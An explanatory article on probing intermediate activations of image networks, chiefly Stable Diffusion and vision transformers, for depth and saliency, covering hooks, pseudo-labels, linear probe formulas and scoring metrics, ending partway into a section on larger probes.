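# Probing a neural network partway through its computation to find image structure in its activations

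## Activations, image generators and probes

Probing is a method for studying what a neural network has computed partway between its input and its output. A researcher runs the network, copies the numbers it holds at a chosen stage, and trains a second, much smaller network to predict some property from those numbers alone. If the small network predicts well on cases outside its training set, the numbers carry information about the property. The method took shape around 2015 and 2016 in research on language and image recognition. Researchers have since applied it to image generators, which produce a picture from a written description. In these networks they often probe for spatial properties, such as how far away each part of a scene is or which pixels belong to the main object.

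In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) applied the method to Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator. They found maps of depth and foreground inside it while the picture still looked like noise. Judging such a result requires knowing what the copied numbers are and how the generator produces a picture.

### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the result on. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little until the network's output is close to the desired one. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the numbers the layers compute, called activations, change from one input to the next.

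In an image network the activations have a spatial layout. A colour photograph enters as a grid of, say, 224 × 224 pixels, with red, green and blue values at each pixel. Many image networks then run the same set of small pattern detectors at every position, so the output of a layer is again a grid, with one value per detector at each location. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes this as a cube of activations, in which two axes give the position in the image and the third, the channel, gives the detector. Its dimensions are usually written as height × width × channels. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the grid gets coarser and the number of channels grows, from 224 × 224 × 3 at the input to 28 × 28 × 512 partway through and 7 × 7 × 2048 at the end.

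Sometimes one channel corresponds to something a person can name. GoogLeNet, another classifier, has several channels that respond to floppy dog ears. But a network could also spread a quantity such as distance over hundreds of channels, which is a good reason to train a probe on the whole vector at a location instead of examining the channels one at a time.

### From a prompt to a picture

A latent diffusion model starts from random numbers and removes noise from them over many steps. The noise-removal recipe came before the "latent" part. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trained a network on deliberately spoiled pictures. For each training picture x₀ they drew a grid of random numbers ε of the same size, picked a step number t between 1 and 1,000, and mixed the two:

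xₜ = aₜ·x₀ + bₜ·ε, where aₜ² + bₜ² = 1

At small t the mixture is nearly all picture, and at t = 1,000 it is nearly all noise. The network receives the mixture and the step number and outputs an estimate ε̂ of the noise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε̂‖². The network uses the same weights at every step. Generation runs in reverse, starting from pure noise, subtracting a scaled share of the predicted noise, and repeating this at the next lower step number until a picture remains. The version by Ho and colleagues also adds a little fresh noise after each subtraction, but some later procedures do not.

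Doing all this on full-size pixels takes a lot of computation, and most of the data in a digital picture describes detail nobody would notice. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, therefore moved the process into a compressed space. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers (the latent) and a decoder turns the latent back into pixels. In Stable Diffusion, the encoder reduces height and width by a factor of eight and keeps four values per location, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. A 512 × 512 picture thus becomes a latent of 64 × 64 × 4, or 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432. The latent keeps the two-dimensional layout of the picture, so its top left corner still describes the top left of the scene.

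Stable Diffusion first uses a text encoder to convert the prompt into a series of vectors. A random number generator then fills a 64 × 64 × 4 grid, called the latent. The noise-predicting network takes in the latent, the step number and the text vectors, and outputs an estimate of the noise. A sampling rule removes part of that noise, and the slightly cleaner latent goes back into the same network. Each pass is called a denoising step. Chen and colleagues used 15 steps per picture, far fewer than the 1,000 in the original method. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

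The noise predictor is a U-Net, a network whose grids of activations shrink and then grow again. In Stable Diffusion they go from 64 × 64 locations down to 8 × 8 and back up. Many of its layers are convolutions, which combine each location only with its near neighbours. This makes it harder for them to compute anything that depends on the whole scene, such as whether a grey patch is a nearby stone or a distant mountain. Self-attention layers can combine information from all locations. At every location the layer computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value, each by weighted sums of the activations there. It compares each location's query with the keys of all locations, then averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match. Cross-attention works the same way, except that the keys and values come from the text vectors, which is how the prompt influences the picture. The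 U-Net of Stable Diffusion contains 16 self-attention layers. Each produces a new grid of activations at every denoising step, so a picture made in 15 steps gives 240 grids to probe.

### Vision transformers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, an image network built almost entirely around self-attention. It cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector by a learned weighted sum, and adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, a self-attention layer mixes information between patches, and a small two-layer network processes each patch separately. The Base model has 12 blocks and keeps 768 values per patch throughout. A 224 × 224 picture gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so the activations form a 14 × 14 × 768 grid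 when the vectors are arranged like the patches in the picture. (One extra vector, which belongs to no patch, is used for classification.) Every layer of a convolutional network has neighbourhood built in, but a vision transformer starts with almost none of that structure. Its position vectors initially carry no information about where the patches lie, so it has to learn the spatial relations between them during training.

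### Scene geometry or surface regularities

Stable Diffusion produces pictures in which roads recede, furniture stands on floors and near objects hide far ones, although it was never explicitly taught these spatial relationships. According to CompVis, it was trained on captioned pictures from the LAION collection, with a loss that compared the noise added to a latent with the noise that the U-Net predicted. The version that Chen and colleagues probed was trained without depth information, but a later release accepted depth maps as an extra input.

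There are two possible explanations for the coherent scenes. The generator may have learned a very large number of surface regularities, such as that paving gets finer towards the top of a street scene or that backgrounds are often blurred, and pictures that follow enough of these look deep to a human viewer. In that case, distance itself would appear nowhere in the computation. Alternatively, the network may compute something like a depth map, a value for the distance of each region from the viewpoint, and the colours and textures depend on it. The finished pictures can't be used to tell which explanation is correct, because both predict pictures that look right. The generator's failures don't help much either. According to the model card, it does badly with prompts such as "A red cube on top of a blue sphere", but that is a failure to follow the text, and the resulting scene may still have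 sensible depth.

The network had only statistics to learn from, so a depth map inside it would itself be a product of surface regularities. Finding one would still show that training had condensed many regularities into a single quantity that corresponds to something in the scene. Chen and colleagues tested this by examining the network's activations for depth maps and for saliency masks, which mark each pixel as main object or background.

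### The origin of the probe

The name and the method for vision networks come from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Research on language had got there at about the same time: Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to two studies of 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio worked with image classifiers. At each layer they took the activations h and trained a separate classifier of the simplest kind,

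softmax(W·h + b),

where W and b are the probe's own weights and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the possible labels. They compared such probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. A thermometer should not heat what it measures, so they blocked the training signal of the probe from reaching the network. The network under study stays frozen, and only the probe learns. A probe this simple also has a practical advantage, in that its training problem is convex: there are no poor local solutions for the training to get stuck in.

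In ResNet-50, the probes sorted ImageNet photographs into a thousand object classes. The error rate fell from 99% for a probe on the input pixels to 31% for a probe on the final block, with almost unbroken improvement in between. Some of that improvement may come from vector length, since Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the whole picture, which gave later probes longer vectors. But vector length cannot explain why the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six successive blocks whose grids all had the same size.

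A probe for image structure has to keep the spatial grid that Alain and Bengio pooled away. A linear probe for depth applies the same weights at every location and outputs one number there, so its predictions form a map. On their project page, Chen and colleagues describe training such a probe as a search for the direction in activation space along which the vectors best line up with near and far.

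### Present, readable, used

In ResNet-50, linear probes on later layers did far better than probes on earlier ones, even though the later layers cannot hold more information about the object class than the pixels do. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, and the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does. Alain and Bengio's explanation was that a linear probe measures the form of the information more than its amount. They compared a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but it is of no use to someone who has to decide quickly whether to run from the lion.

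So "the network represents depth" can mean at least three different things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

It can mean that information about depth is present in the activations, so that some procedure, however elaborate, could recover it. This is a weak claim. The pixels of a finished picture meet the same standard, since ordinary depth-estimation programs recover relative distance from them. In an image generator, the claim can be even weaker. If the sampling rule adds no fresh noise, the prompt and the random starting latent together determine the whole picture. All the information about its depth is therefore present before the first denoising step, but recovering it requires running the entire generator.

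Depth is *linearly readable* if a weighted sum of the activations at each location predicts it well. This is a stronger claim than saying that the activations contain information about depth. A linear probe can do very little computation, so if it succeeds, the network must already have done most of the work of turning an image into distances. An attention layer could also use a linearly readable property directly, because its queries, keys and values are weighted sums too. Failure is harder to interpret, because the activations may still encode the property in a way that a linear probe can't read.

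Neither claim implies that the network *uses* the property. Belinkov attributes this problem to the method's design. The network and the probe are trained separately, on different tasks, so the probe's score doesn't show what the network does with the information. Distance might be readable only because it correlates with blur or with height in the picture, while the layers that finish the image depend only on those. A high score can also have other explanations, such as the probe having learned the task itself. To find out whether the generator relies on its depth map, a researcher has to change the activations during a run and see whether the depth of the picture changes with them.

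## Stopping the run and recording the activations

A network normally returns only its final output, and the program discards each layer's activations once no later layer needs them. To train a probe, a researcher first has to save the activations. The usual tool is a hook, a small function that the researcher attaches to a layer and the software calls whenever that layer finishes.

### Attaching a hook

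PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, has built-in hooks. PyTorch's documentation page *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* covers a version that attaches to every layer at once and is meant only for debugging. Probing studies normally use the single-layer version, which works the same way. The hook receives the layer, its input and its output, and can return a modified output for the next layers to use. If it returns nothing, the run continues unchanged. Attaching a hook produces a handle, which the researcher later uses to remove it.

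For one layer of Stable Diffusion, the procedure looks like this in simplified code:

```
records = {}

def copy_output(layer, input, output):
    records[step] = copy(output)      # returns nothing

handle = chosen_layer.attach_hook(copy_output)

latent = random_grid(64, 64, 4)
for step in 1 to 15:
    noise  = unet(latent, step, text_vectors)   # hook fires here
    latent = remove_some(noise, latent)

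handle.remove()
picture = decoder(latent)
```

The hook fires once per denoising step, so this run produces 15 grids of activations from the chosen layer. The function can record a single step by checking the step number and ignoring the other steps. The function has to copy the activations into separate memory, because the program may reuse the memory that held the originals. Chen and colleagues also kept the prompt and the starting latent of every picture. These are enough to repeat the run later and record a different layer, as long as the sampling rule adds no fresh noise.

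"Stopping" the network usually means copying its activations while the run continues. The finished picture is the same as it would have been without the hook. A researcher who doesn't need the output can abandon the run once the copy is made. NNsight, a library for examining and editing a network's activations, has a command for this, and NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices* claims that it often makes recording two to five times faster. The saving is smaller when the network is generating a picture step by step. Recording step 5, for example, requires running steps 1 to 4 in full, so the researcher can skip only the rest of step 5 and the later steps.

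Researchers need to actually interrupt the run only when they want to change the activations. Chen and colleagues paused the run before the chosen layer passed on its output, altered the output, put it back and resumed the run. Everything computed afterwards, including all later denoising steps, depended on the altered values.

At each step, Stable Diffusion usually processes the same latent twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two noise estimates so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. This is called classifier-free guidance. A hook records activations from both passes, so the researcher has to decide which to keep. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) uses only the activations from the pass with the prompt. In *Diffusion Hyperfeatures* (2023), Luo, Dunlap and colleagues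 kept those activations for generated pictures but used the empty-prompt ones for photographs, so they didn't have to write a prompt for each photograph.

### Generated pictures and photographs

The code above records activations while the network generates a picture, but it is also possible to start from a photograph. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion*, used both methods to find matching points in different pictures, such as the same body part on a duck and a penguin. For generated pictures, they took the activations at a chosen step. A photograph has no generation steps to record, because the network didn't generate it, and a clean photograph is unlike the noisy inputs the network was trained on. They therefore mixed the photograph (for Stable Diffusion, its latent) with noise, as in training, and ran the U-Net once on the result.

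The step number t has to be chosen in advance, and it counts in the opposite direction from the steps of a generation run. Step 1 of 15 is the noisiest, whereas t = 1 out of 1,000 is almost clean. Tang and colleagues searched over t and the layer for each task. They also averaged the activations over several draws of noise, because activations from a single draw are unstable. Averaging is sensible if the goal is a good description of the photograph, but it is a drawback when studying the network, because the network did not pass through the average state in any run.

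Only recording during generation can show when a property appears. At an early step, the latent depends only on the starting noise, the prompt and the network's previous steps, so a depth map found there belongs to a scene that the network is still producing. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) describes a language model trained to answer questions about the final picture from activations recorded while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a later generator, was generating it. The answers suggested that the activations contained information about the final picture before a viewer could make it out in the decoded intermediate pictures. When the experimenters shuffled the activations between pictures, performance was consistently low, so the language model was not just guessing what pictures usually contain.

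In this mode, nobody can measure the true distances because the scene never existed. A photograph can come with distances from a depth sensor, and researchers can run other networks on the same photograph for comparison. But a noised photograph already contains a finished scene, however faintly. If a probe recovers depth from it at a high noise level, the network can extract depth from a badly degraded picture. That doesn't show whether the network would settle the depth that early in a picture it generates itself.

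At very high noise levels, even the first conclusion becomes doubtful. Luo and colleagues found that the activations then drift away from the photograph and may contain details that are not in it. In one of their examples, a cat's white belly merged with the white background. To address this, they used inversion, running the sampling procedure backwards from the clean photograph to noise and recording the activations on the way. Each input then comes from the network's previous output instead of from a fresh mixture with random numbers. They used 50 steps and kept the activations from every fifth step. In the same example, the inverted run preserved the outline of the whole cat. They also trained a small network on activations from inverted photographs and could apply it to activations from generated pictures. This is some evidence that the two kinds of activations are compatible, at least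 for matching points.

Another option is to train a separate feature extractor to reproduce the U-Net's activations from images without added noise, as *CleanDIFT* (2024) did for 11 stages. In the examples shown, its features gave visibly fewer wrong matches than standard features recorded at t = 261. But its activations come from a different trained network, so they are unsuitable for studying what Stable Diffusion itself computes.

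### What one activation vector covers

The shrinking half of the U-Net is called its encoder and the growing half its decoder. Neither is part of the autoencoder. Chen and colleagues list the 16 self-attention layers of Stable Diffusion v1 with their grid sizes. The last column is the picture's width, 512 pixels, divided by the grid's width.

| Part of the U-Net | Self-attention layers | Activations per layer | Pixels per vector |
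|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder block 1 | 2 | 64 × 64 × 320 | 8 × 8 |
| Encoder block 2 | 2 | 32 × 32 × 640 | 16 × 16 |
| Encoder block 3 | 2 | 16 × 16 × 1280 | 32 × 32 |
| Bottleneck | 1 | 8 × 8 × 1280 | 64 × 64 |
| Decoder block 2 | 3 | 16 × 16 × 1280 | 32 × 32 |
| Decoder block 3 | 3 | 32 × 32 × 640 | 16 × 16 |
| Decoder block 4 | 3 | 64 × 64 × 320 | 8 × 8 |

Encoder block 4 and decoder block 1 contain no self-attention layers.

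In a 16 × 16 layer, the vector in the top left corner corresponds to the top left 32 × 32 pixels of the picture. A linear probe produces one depth value for that whole square, even if the edge of a table runs through it. In the bottleneck, each square is 64 pixels wide, so the whole picture has only 64 vectors. The coarser layers partly make up for this with longer vectors, which can hold more information about each square. A vector's information isn't limited to its own square, because self-attention has already mixed in information from the rest of the picture. The vector for a patch of bare wall may well depend on the furniture in front of it.

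A vision transformer is simpler to record. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) ran photographs of 224 × 224 pixels through a ViT-B/16, the Base model with 16 × 16 patches, and copied the vectors once before the first block and once after each of the 12 blocks. Leaving out the extra vector used for classification, this gives 13 × 196 × 768 numbers per image, or about two million, whereas a single step of Stable Diffusion produces about 11.6 million in its self-attention layers alone. Every vector covers a 16 × 16 patch at every depth, so differences between layers cannot come from a change in resolution, as they can in Stable Diffusion. The network also processes each photograph in one pass, so there are no denoising steps to choose from.

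### Where to record inside a block

"The activations of block 8" is still ambiguous. A vision transformer block updates the vector h at each location in two stages:

h ← h + attention(norm(h))
h ← h + MLP(norm(h))

Here norm rescales the vector to a standard range, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the block's small two-layer network. Each stage adds its result to h, so a researcher can record what the attention layer adds, what the MLP adds, or h itself. This running sum is often called the residual stream.

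Recording both the running sum and what each block adds to it helps to show where the network computed a property such as depth. Suppose a probe reads depth accurately from the running sum after block 8. Block 8 may have computed the depth, or block 5 may have computed it and the later blocks left it in place. If a probe on only what block 8 added fails, the depth information probably came from an earlier block.

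The choice of recording point also affects the probe's accuracy. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, recorded activations at eight points in each block of an 86-million-parameter vision transformer and trained linear probes on them to classify images from 11 datasets. The usual choice, the running sum at the end of the block, matched the best result on only one dataset. The best point overall was inside the MLP, after its nonlinear function, and the output of the MLP's second layer was the worst on eight datasets. On sketches, which look very different from the network's training photographs, accuracy at the best layer was 34.9% inside the MLP, 33.0% at the end of the block and 28.5% at the MLP's output.

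A larger study by an overlapping group, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern after training nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision networks and 18 datasets. The point inside the MLP was best in 65% of the combinations of network and dataset, against 6% for the running sum at the end of a block. The study picked the best point by test score, so a researcher who has to choose beforehand will gain less than these figures suggest.

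There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to depth maps. First, both studies classified whole images from a single vector per picture, so the same points may not be best for reading a value at each location. Second, the MLP of a standard vision transformer widens each vector fourfold (from 768 to 3,072 values in the Base model) before narrowing it again. A probe inside the MLP therefore has four times as many weights to fit, which could account for part of its advantage.

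The distinction applies to image generators too. Many recent ones are diffusion transformers, which use transformer blocks in place of a U-Net. *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports on several that the team trained, comparing the two kinds of addition in the early blocks. The attention layers added smaller vectors that pointed more along the existing sum, while the MLPs added larger ones that were closer to perpendicular to it. In the last blocks, the running sum also fills up with the signal for the network's output. Matching points by comparing vectors directly worked worse there, but a trained linear layer recovered much of the lost performance. Information that seems to have disappeared from the running sum may therefore only be mixed with something else.

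Published studies differ widely in what they record. Chen and colleagues recorded the output of the self-attention layers, while Luo and colleagues recorded the output of convolutional blocks just before the attention layers. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* subtracts the input of one cross-attention layer from its output, which isolates what that layer changed. *DifFRACT* (2026) focuses on the MLPs of FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer. If results from two of these studies differ on where a property appears, the recording point is one of the first things to check.

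### Current tools

A plain PyTorch hook is enough for a study of one layer. Recording many layers, steps and images is mostly bookkeeping, which several libraries handle. NNsight works with language models and image generators, and since version 0.5 it has a built-in cache that can collect activations from several layers. *TDHook* (2025) describes a lighter framework for creating hooks and managing what they store. Prisma, released in 2025, supports vision transformers and video networks.

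*DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit built for text-to-image generators. The researcher lists the layers and denoising steps in a configuration file, and the toolkit can record from the text encoder, U-Net, latents and decoder. It includes procedures for finding influential layers, steering the output, mapping one network's activations onto another's, and training sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a few learned features. Each run also logs the model version, random seeds, data split and exact layers involved. This record is useful for probing because a grid of activations cannot be matched to its picture without the layer, step and seed. The toolkit does not yet support FLUX-type generators, which still require a more general library or hand-written hooks.

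## Training the second network: labels, architecture and scoring

To train a probe, a researcher needs the recorded activations and a label for each picture. The label is the answer the probe should learn to predict, such as a depth map or a saliency mask. Generated pictures don't come with labels, so the researcher has to get them from another source.

### Labels from other networks

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, each from a different prompt and starting latent, then used two other networks to label them. The prompts came from LAION-Aesthetics, a captioned collection also used to fine-tune the generator, so the scenes were similar to those it had trained on. TRACER, a network that finds the most eye-catching objects in a picture, produced the saliency masks. MiDaS, which estimates depth from a single image, produced the depth maps. Researchers call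 such labels pseudo-labels because they come from another model instead of a measurement or a human annotator.

All the labels describe the finished picture. The probe for step 2 receives activations from step 2 but predicts the mask or depth map of the picture after step 15. A good score at an early step therefore means the activations already contain information about the layout of the finished picture.

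The values in a MiDaS depth map are not distances. According to *MiDaS v3.1* (2023), the network predicts inverse depth up to an unknown scale and shift. If D is the distance of a region, its value is roughly

m = a/D + b

where a and b can differ from picture to picture. With a = 1 and b = 0, objects at 1, 2 and 10 metres get the values 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Larger values mean nearer, and the step from 1 to 2 metres changes the value more than the step from 2 to 10 metres does. A probe trained on these labels thus loses more by misjudging the foreground than by misjudging the distant background.

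MiDaS's developers accepted the unknown scale because it let them train on many datasets whose depth scales didn't match, including frames from 3D films. *Survey on Monocular Metric Depth Estimation* (2025) says that the resulting estimates work well across very different kinds of pictures but are of limited use for tasks that need distances in metres, such as autonomous driving. This limitation matters little for generated pictures, because the scenes they show have no true distances.

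TRACER's criterion for the main object comes indirectly from human judgement. *TRACER* (2021) reports training the network on 10,553 labelled images from DUTS, a dataset for salient object detection. *SalFAU-Net* (2024), a paper on another saliency model, reports that the researchers who built PASCAL-S, another dataset in the field, tracked the gaze of eight people as they viewed the photographs for three seconds. Saliency therefore depends on what attracts viewers as well as on the layout of the scene. Chen and colleagues treat the saliency mask as a two-valued form of depth, but a fence in the foreground can count as background if nobody looks at it.

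### How pseudo-labels and filtering affect the result

A probe trained on MiDaS labels is scored on how closely its output matches them, so a probe that reads the intended layout correctly loses points wherever MiDaS's estimate is wrong. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026), which probes vision-language models for depth with labels from the newer estimator Depth-Anything-3, lists such errors by the estimator among the reasons a linear probe can fail to explain all the variation in its labels. Random errors of this kind make the activations look less informative than they are.

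Systematic errors in the labels can raise a probe's score. Suppose MiDaS tends to place blurred regions far away, even in a close-up where the blurred object is near the camera. A probe that has found only blur in the generator's activations would then match the labels for that object, but its predictions would be wrong when compared with sensor measurements. A high score on pseudo-labels is therefore good evidence that the activations predict how deep the finished picture will look to a depth estimator, and somewhat weaker evidence that they encode distance itself.

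Chen and colleagues also discarded 383 of the 1,000 pictures before training. They removed sexually explicit and violent images by hand, then visually corrupted ones (about 10% of the set), on which MiDaS and TRACER would be unreliable because both were trained on natural images. They also removed pictures with little or no depth, such as black-and-white comic art, and finally those in which TRACER found no salient object. They used 246 of the remaining 617 pictures for training and 371 for testing.

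Some of this filtering was unavoidable, because a depth map of a flat comic panel means little. But the filter selects pictures in which the generator succeeded. Corrupted pictures could have helped show whether the generator had a sensible depth map and failed to draw the scene, or never had one. The last filter probably also raises the saliency scores a little, because it removes pictures that TRACER handled poorly. The results therefore apply to coherent scenes with a recognisable main object. Comparisons within the study are still fair, because the probes for every layer and step used the same 617 pictures. The random-weight control, in which the probes read an untrained copy of the generator, used them too.

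### Labels for photographs

In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) avoided pseudo-labels by probing Stable Diffusion with annotated photographs. For depth they used NYU Depth V2, a collection of indoor photographs with hand-labelled objects and a distance for every pixel. Their probe received two regions of a photograph, such as a chair and a cupboard, and had to decide which was farther away on average, rather than produce a depth map. They used 400 photographs for training, 100 for choosing the layer and noise level, and 654 for testing, which gave 24,880 test pairs.

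The probe is a linear classifier applied to v_A − v_B, the difference between the average activation vectors of the two regions. Since

w·(v_A − v_B) = w·v_A − w·v_B,

this amounts to giving each region a single depth score and comparing the two scores, apart from a constant offset. The probe thus looks for a depth direction in the activations, as Chen and colleagues' does, but it only needs to get the order right. The task is also easier because Zhan and colleagues kept only pairs in which one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other.

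That difference matters when comparing scores. Zhan and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive pair above a random negative one (guessing gives 50%). On depth, Stable Diffusion reached 99.6%, and OpenCLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, reached 99.2%. In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict complete depth maps on the same collection, and a related CLIP network did badly. Its maps were blurry and seemed to rest on rough expectations such as "floor pixels are close". The two results are not strictly comparable, because the CLIP networks differed in size and the probes differed in design. Still, knowing roughly where floors and walls usually are would often be enough to tell which of two regions is farther away.

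Researchers using real photographs can also choose how to match the labels to the coarse activation grid. Sanghavi shrank the labels, giving each 16 × 16 patch of an NYU photograph the mean distance of its pixels, divided by 10 metres. A second probe was trained to detect edges, using labels from BSDS500, in which several people (typically four to nine) had traced the outlines in each photograph. Sanghavi labelled a patch as an edge if it touched any outline that most of them had drawn, and 32% of patches did. Shrinking the labels matches them to the resolution of the probe's output, but the score then doesn't measure detail smaller than a patch.

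Pseudo-labels are now also common for real footage. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) probed video networks on two collections that already had 3D annotations, but replaced these with the output of VGGT, a network that reconstructs scenes from many views. VGGT received every frame of a video, while the probe received activations for only four. They consider the new labels much more accurate than the original ones. That may not hold for every scene, but giving the labelling model more frames than the probe is a sensible way to reduce label errors.

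### The linear probe in formulas

Let h be the activation vector at one location, with c numbers in it. Chen and colleagues' depth probe has c weights, one for each number, and predicts

d̂ = w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_c h_c.

Applied across a 16 × 16 layer, the second network produces a 16 × 16 map of predictions, but the labels have 512 × 512 values. Chen and colleagues therefore enlarged the map to 512 × 512 by interpolation, which fills in the values between neighbouring predictions, and compared it with the label pixel by pixel.

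Suppose a layer had only three numbers per location. At one location the vector is h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe's weights are w = (0.4, 0.3, −0.2). The prediction is

0.4·2 + 0.3·(−1) + (−0.2)·0.5 = 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.4.

If the next location has the vector (1, 2, −1), its prediction is 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.2. After linear interpolation, a pixel halfway between the centres of the two squares gets 0.8.

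Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. For depth, Chen and colleagues used the Huber loss. With e as the prediction minus the label and a threshold of 1, a common choice, it equals

½e² if |e| ≤ 1, and |e| − ½ otherwise.

An error of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.045, and an error of 3 gives a loss of 2.5, whereas half the squared error would be 4.5. Large errors therefore influence the weights less than they would under a squared loss, which is useful if some labels are badly wrong.

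Suppose the label at the first location is 0.7, ignoring the enlargement. The error e is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is e·h = (−0.6, 0.3, −0.15), and a training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are (0.46, 0.27, −0.185), and the prediction for the same vector rises to 0.56. The vector h doesn't change, because the generator is frozen.

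The saliency probe has two sets of weights, one for "main object" and one for "background", and so computes two scores at each location. After enlarging both maps of scores, the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(object) = exp(s_obj) / (exp(s_obj) + exp(s_bg)).

Suppose the weights above give the object score, 0.4, and the background weights are (−0.1, 0.5, 0.4), so the background score is −0.2 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.5. The exponentials of the two scores are 1.49 and 0.61, so the probability of "object" is 1.49 / (1.49 + 0.61) = 0.71. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave the correct answer. It is 0.34 if the pixel belongs to the object and 1.24 if it belongs to the background.

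The final mask assigns each pixel to the class with the higher score. This helps explain why Chen and colleagues found that the masks followed details as fine as human limbs and chair legs, although the activations came from a much coarser grid. At the location above, the object score leads by 0.9. If it trails by 0.3 at the next location, 32 pixels away, linear interpolation puts the boundary 24 pixels from the first location. The outline can therefore fall anywhere between two grid points, although an object that fits entirely between them can still disappear.

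These probes are tiny, with 1,280 weights for depth and 2,560 for saliency in the layers with 1,280 channels. A 16 × 16 layer supplies almost 63,000 vectors from the 246 training pictures, but neighbouring vectors are similar, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated vectors would. For each property, Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of the 240 combinations of layer and step. They used the same optimiser, learning rate and number of passes through the data for every probe, so that a better score for one layer could not be due to longer training.

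They also tried adding a smoothness term to the loss, which penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring depth values. It made the predictions worse. In the 8 × 8 bottleneck, the error rose from 0.594 to 0.639. Depth changes gradually between neighbouring pixels in most pictures, but neighbouring squares in the bottleneck are 64 pixels apart, so one may well show a person and the other a distant wall.

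### Dice and RMSE

To score the saliency masks, Chen and colleagues used the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between two masks A and B:

Dice = 2·|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Dice score is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks with no pixel in common. For example, if the labelled object covers 20 pixels and the probe marks 25, 18 of them correctly, the score is 2·18 / (20 + 25) = 0.8.

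Accuracy would be misleading here. The probe got 9 pixels wrong (2 missed and 7 added), so its accuracy is 91%. A probe that labeled every pixel background would still reach 80% accuracy, but its Dice score would be 0. Labeling every pixel object gives a Dice score of 2·20 / (20 + 100) = 0.33, so a probe can score well above zero without having learned anything.

For depth they used RMSE, the root mean square error:

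RMSE = √(mean of (d̂ − d)²)

Suppose the labels at four pixels are 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, and the predictions are 2.1, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1. The errors are 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, their squares average 0.105, and the RMSE is 0.32. The RMSE is higher than the average size of the errors, 0.25, because squaring gives the one large error most of the weight.

Unlike Dice, RMSE has no fixed range, so its meaning depends on the scale of the labels. Chen and colleagues don't state the scale of their depth values, so their RMSEs can't be converted into distances or compared with those in other papers. They can still be compared with each other, including with the RMSE of the random-weight control. Sanghavi's scale is known, so an average error of 0.0875 on the NYU photographs means 87.5 centimetres.

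The unknown scale and shift in MiDaS labels also complicate scoring. *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation* (2019), which introduced MiDaS, uses a least-squares fit to find the scale and shift that bring each prediction closest to the true values, then counts only the remaining error. If the predictions are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and the true values are 1, 2 and 3, multiplying by 5 and adding 0.5 gives a perfect match. *From Recovery to Drop-off* aligns its probes' predictions in the same way. Chen and colleagues describe no such step, so part of their error may come from changes in MiDaS's scale between pictures, which a probe with one fixed set of weights has no obvious way to predict.

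Many recent studies report a third measure, threshold accuracy (δ₁), which is the share of pixels for which the predicted and true distances differ by a factor of less than 1.25. At a true distance of 4 metres, any prediction between 3.2 and 5 metres counts as correct, while predictions of 5.1 and 50 metres count as equally wrong. Because the measure uses ratios, it allows larger errors for distant objects.

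### Larger probes

A linear probe misses any information that a weighted sum of the activations can't extract. Suppose a single activation x encodes depth as its absolute value, so that −2 and 2 both mean a depth of 2. No choice of weight turns x into |x|. A per-location MLP can compute |x| because it takes several weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero and adds up the results, which here gives max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|. Like a linear probe, it uses activations from only one location at a time.

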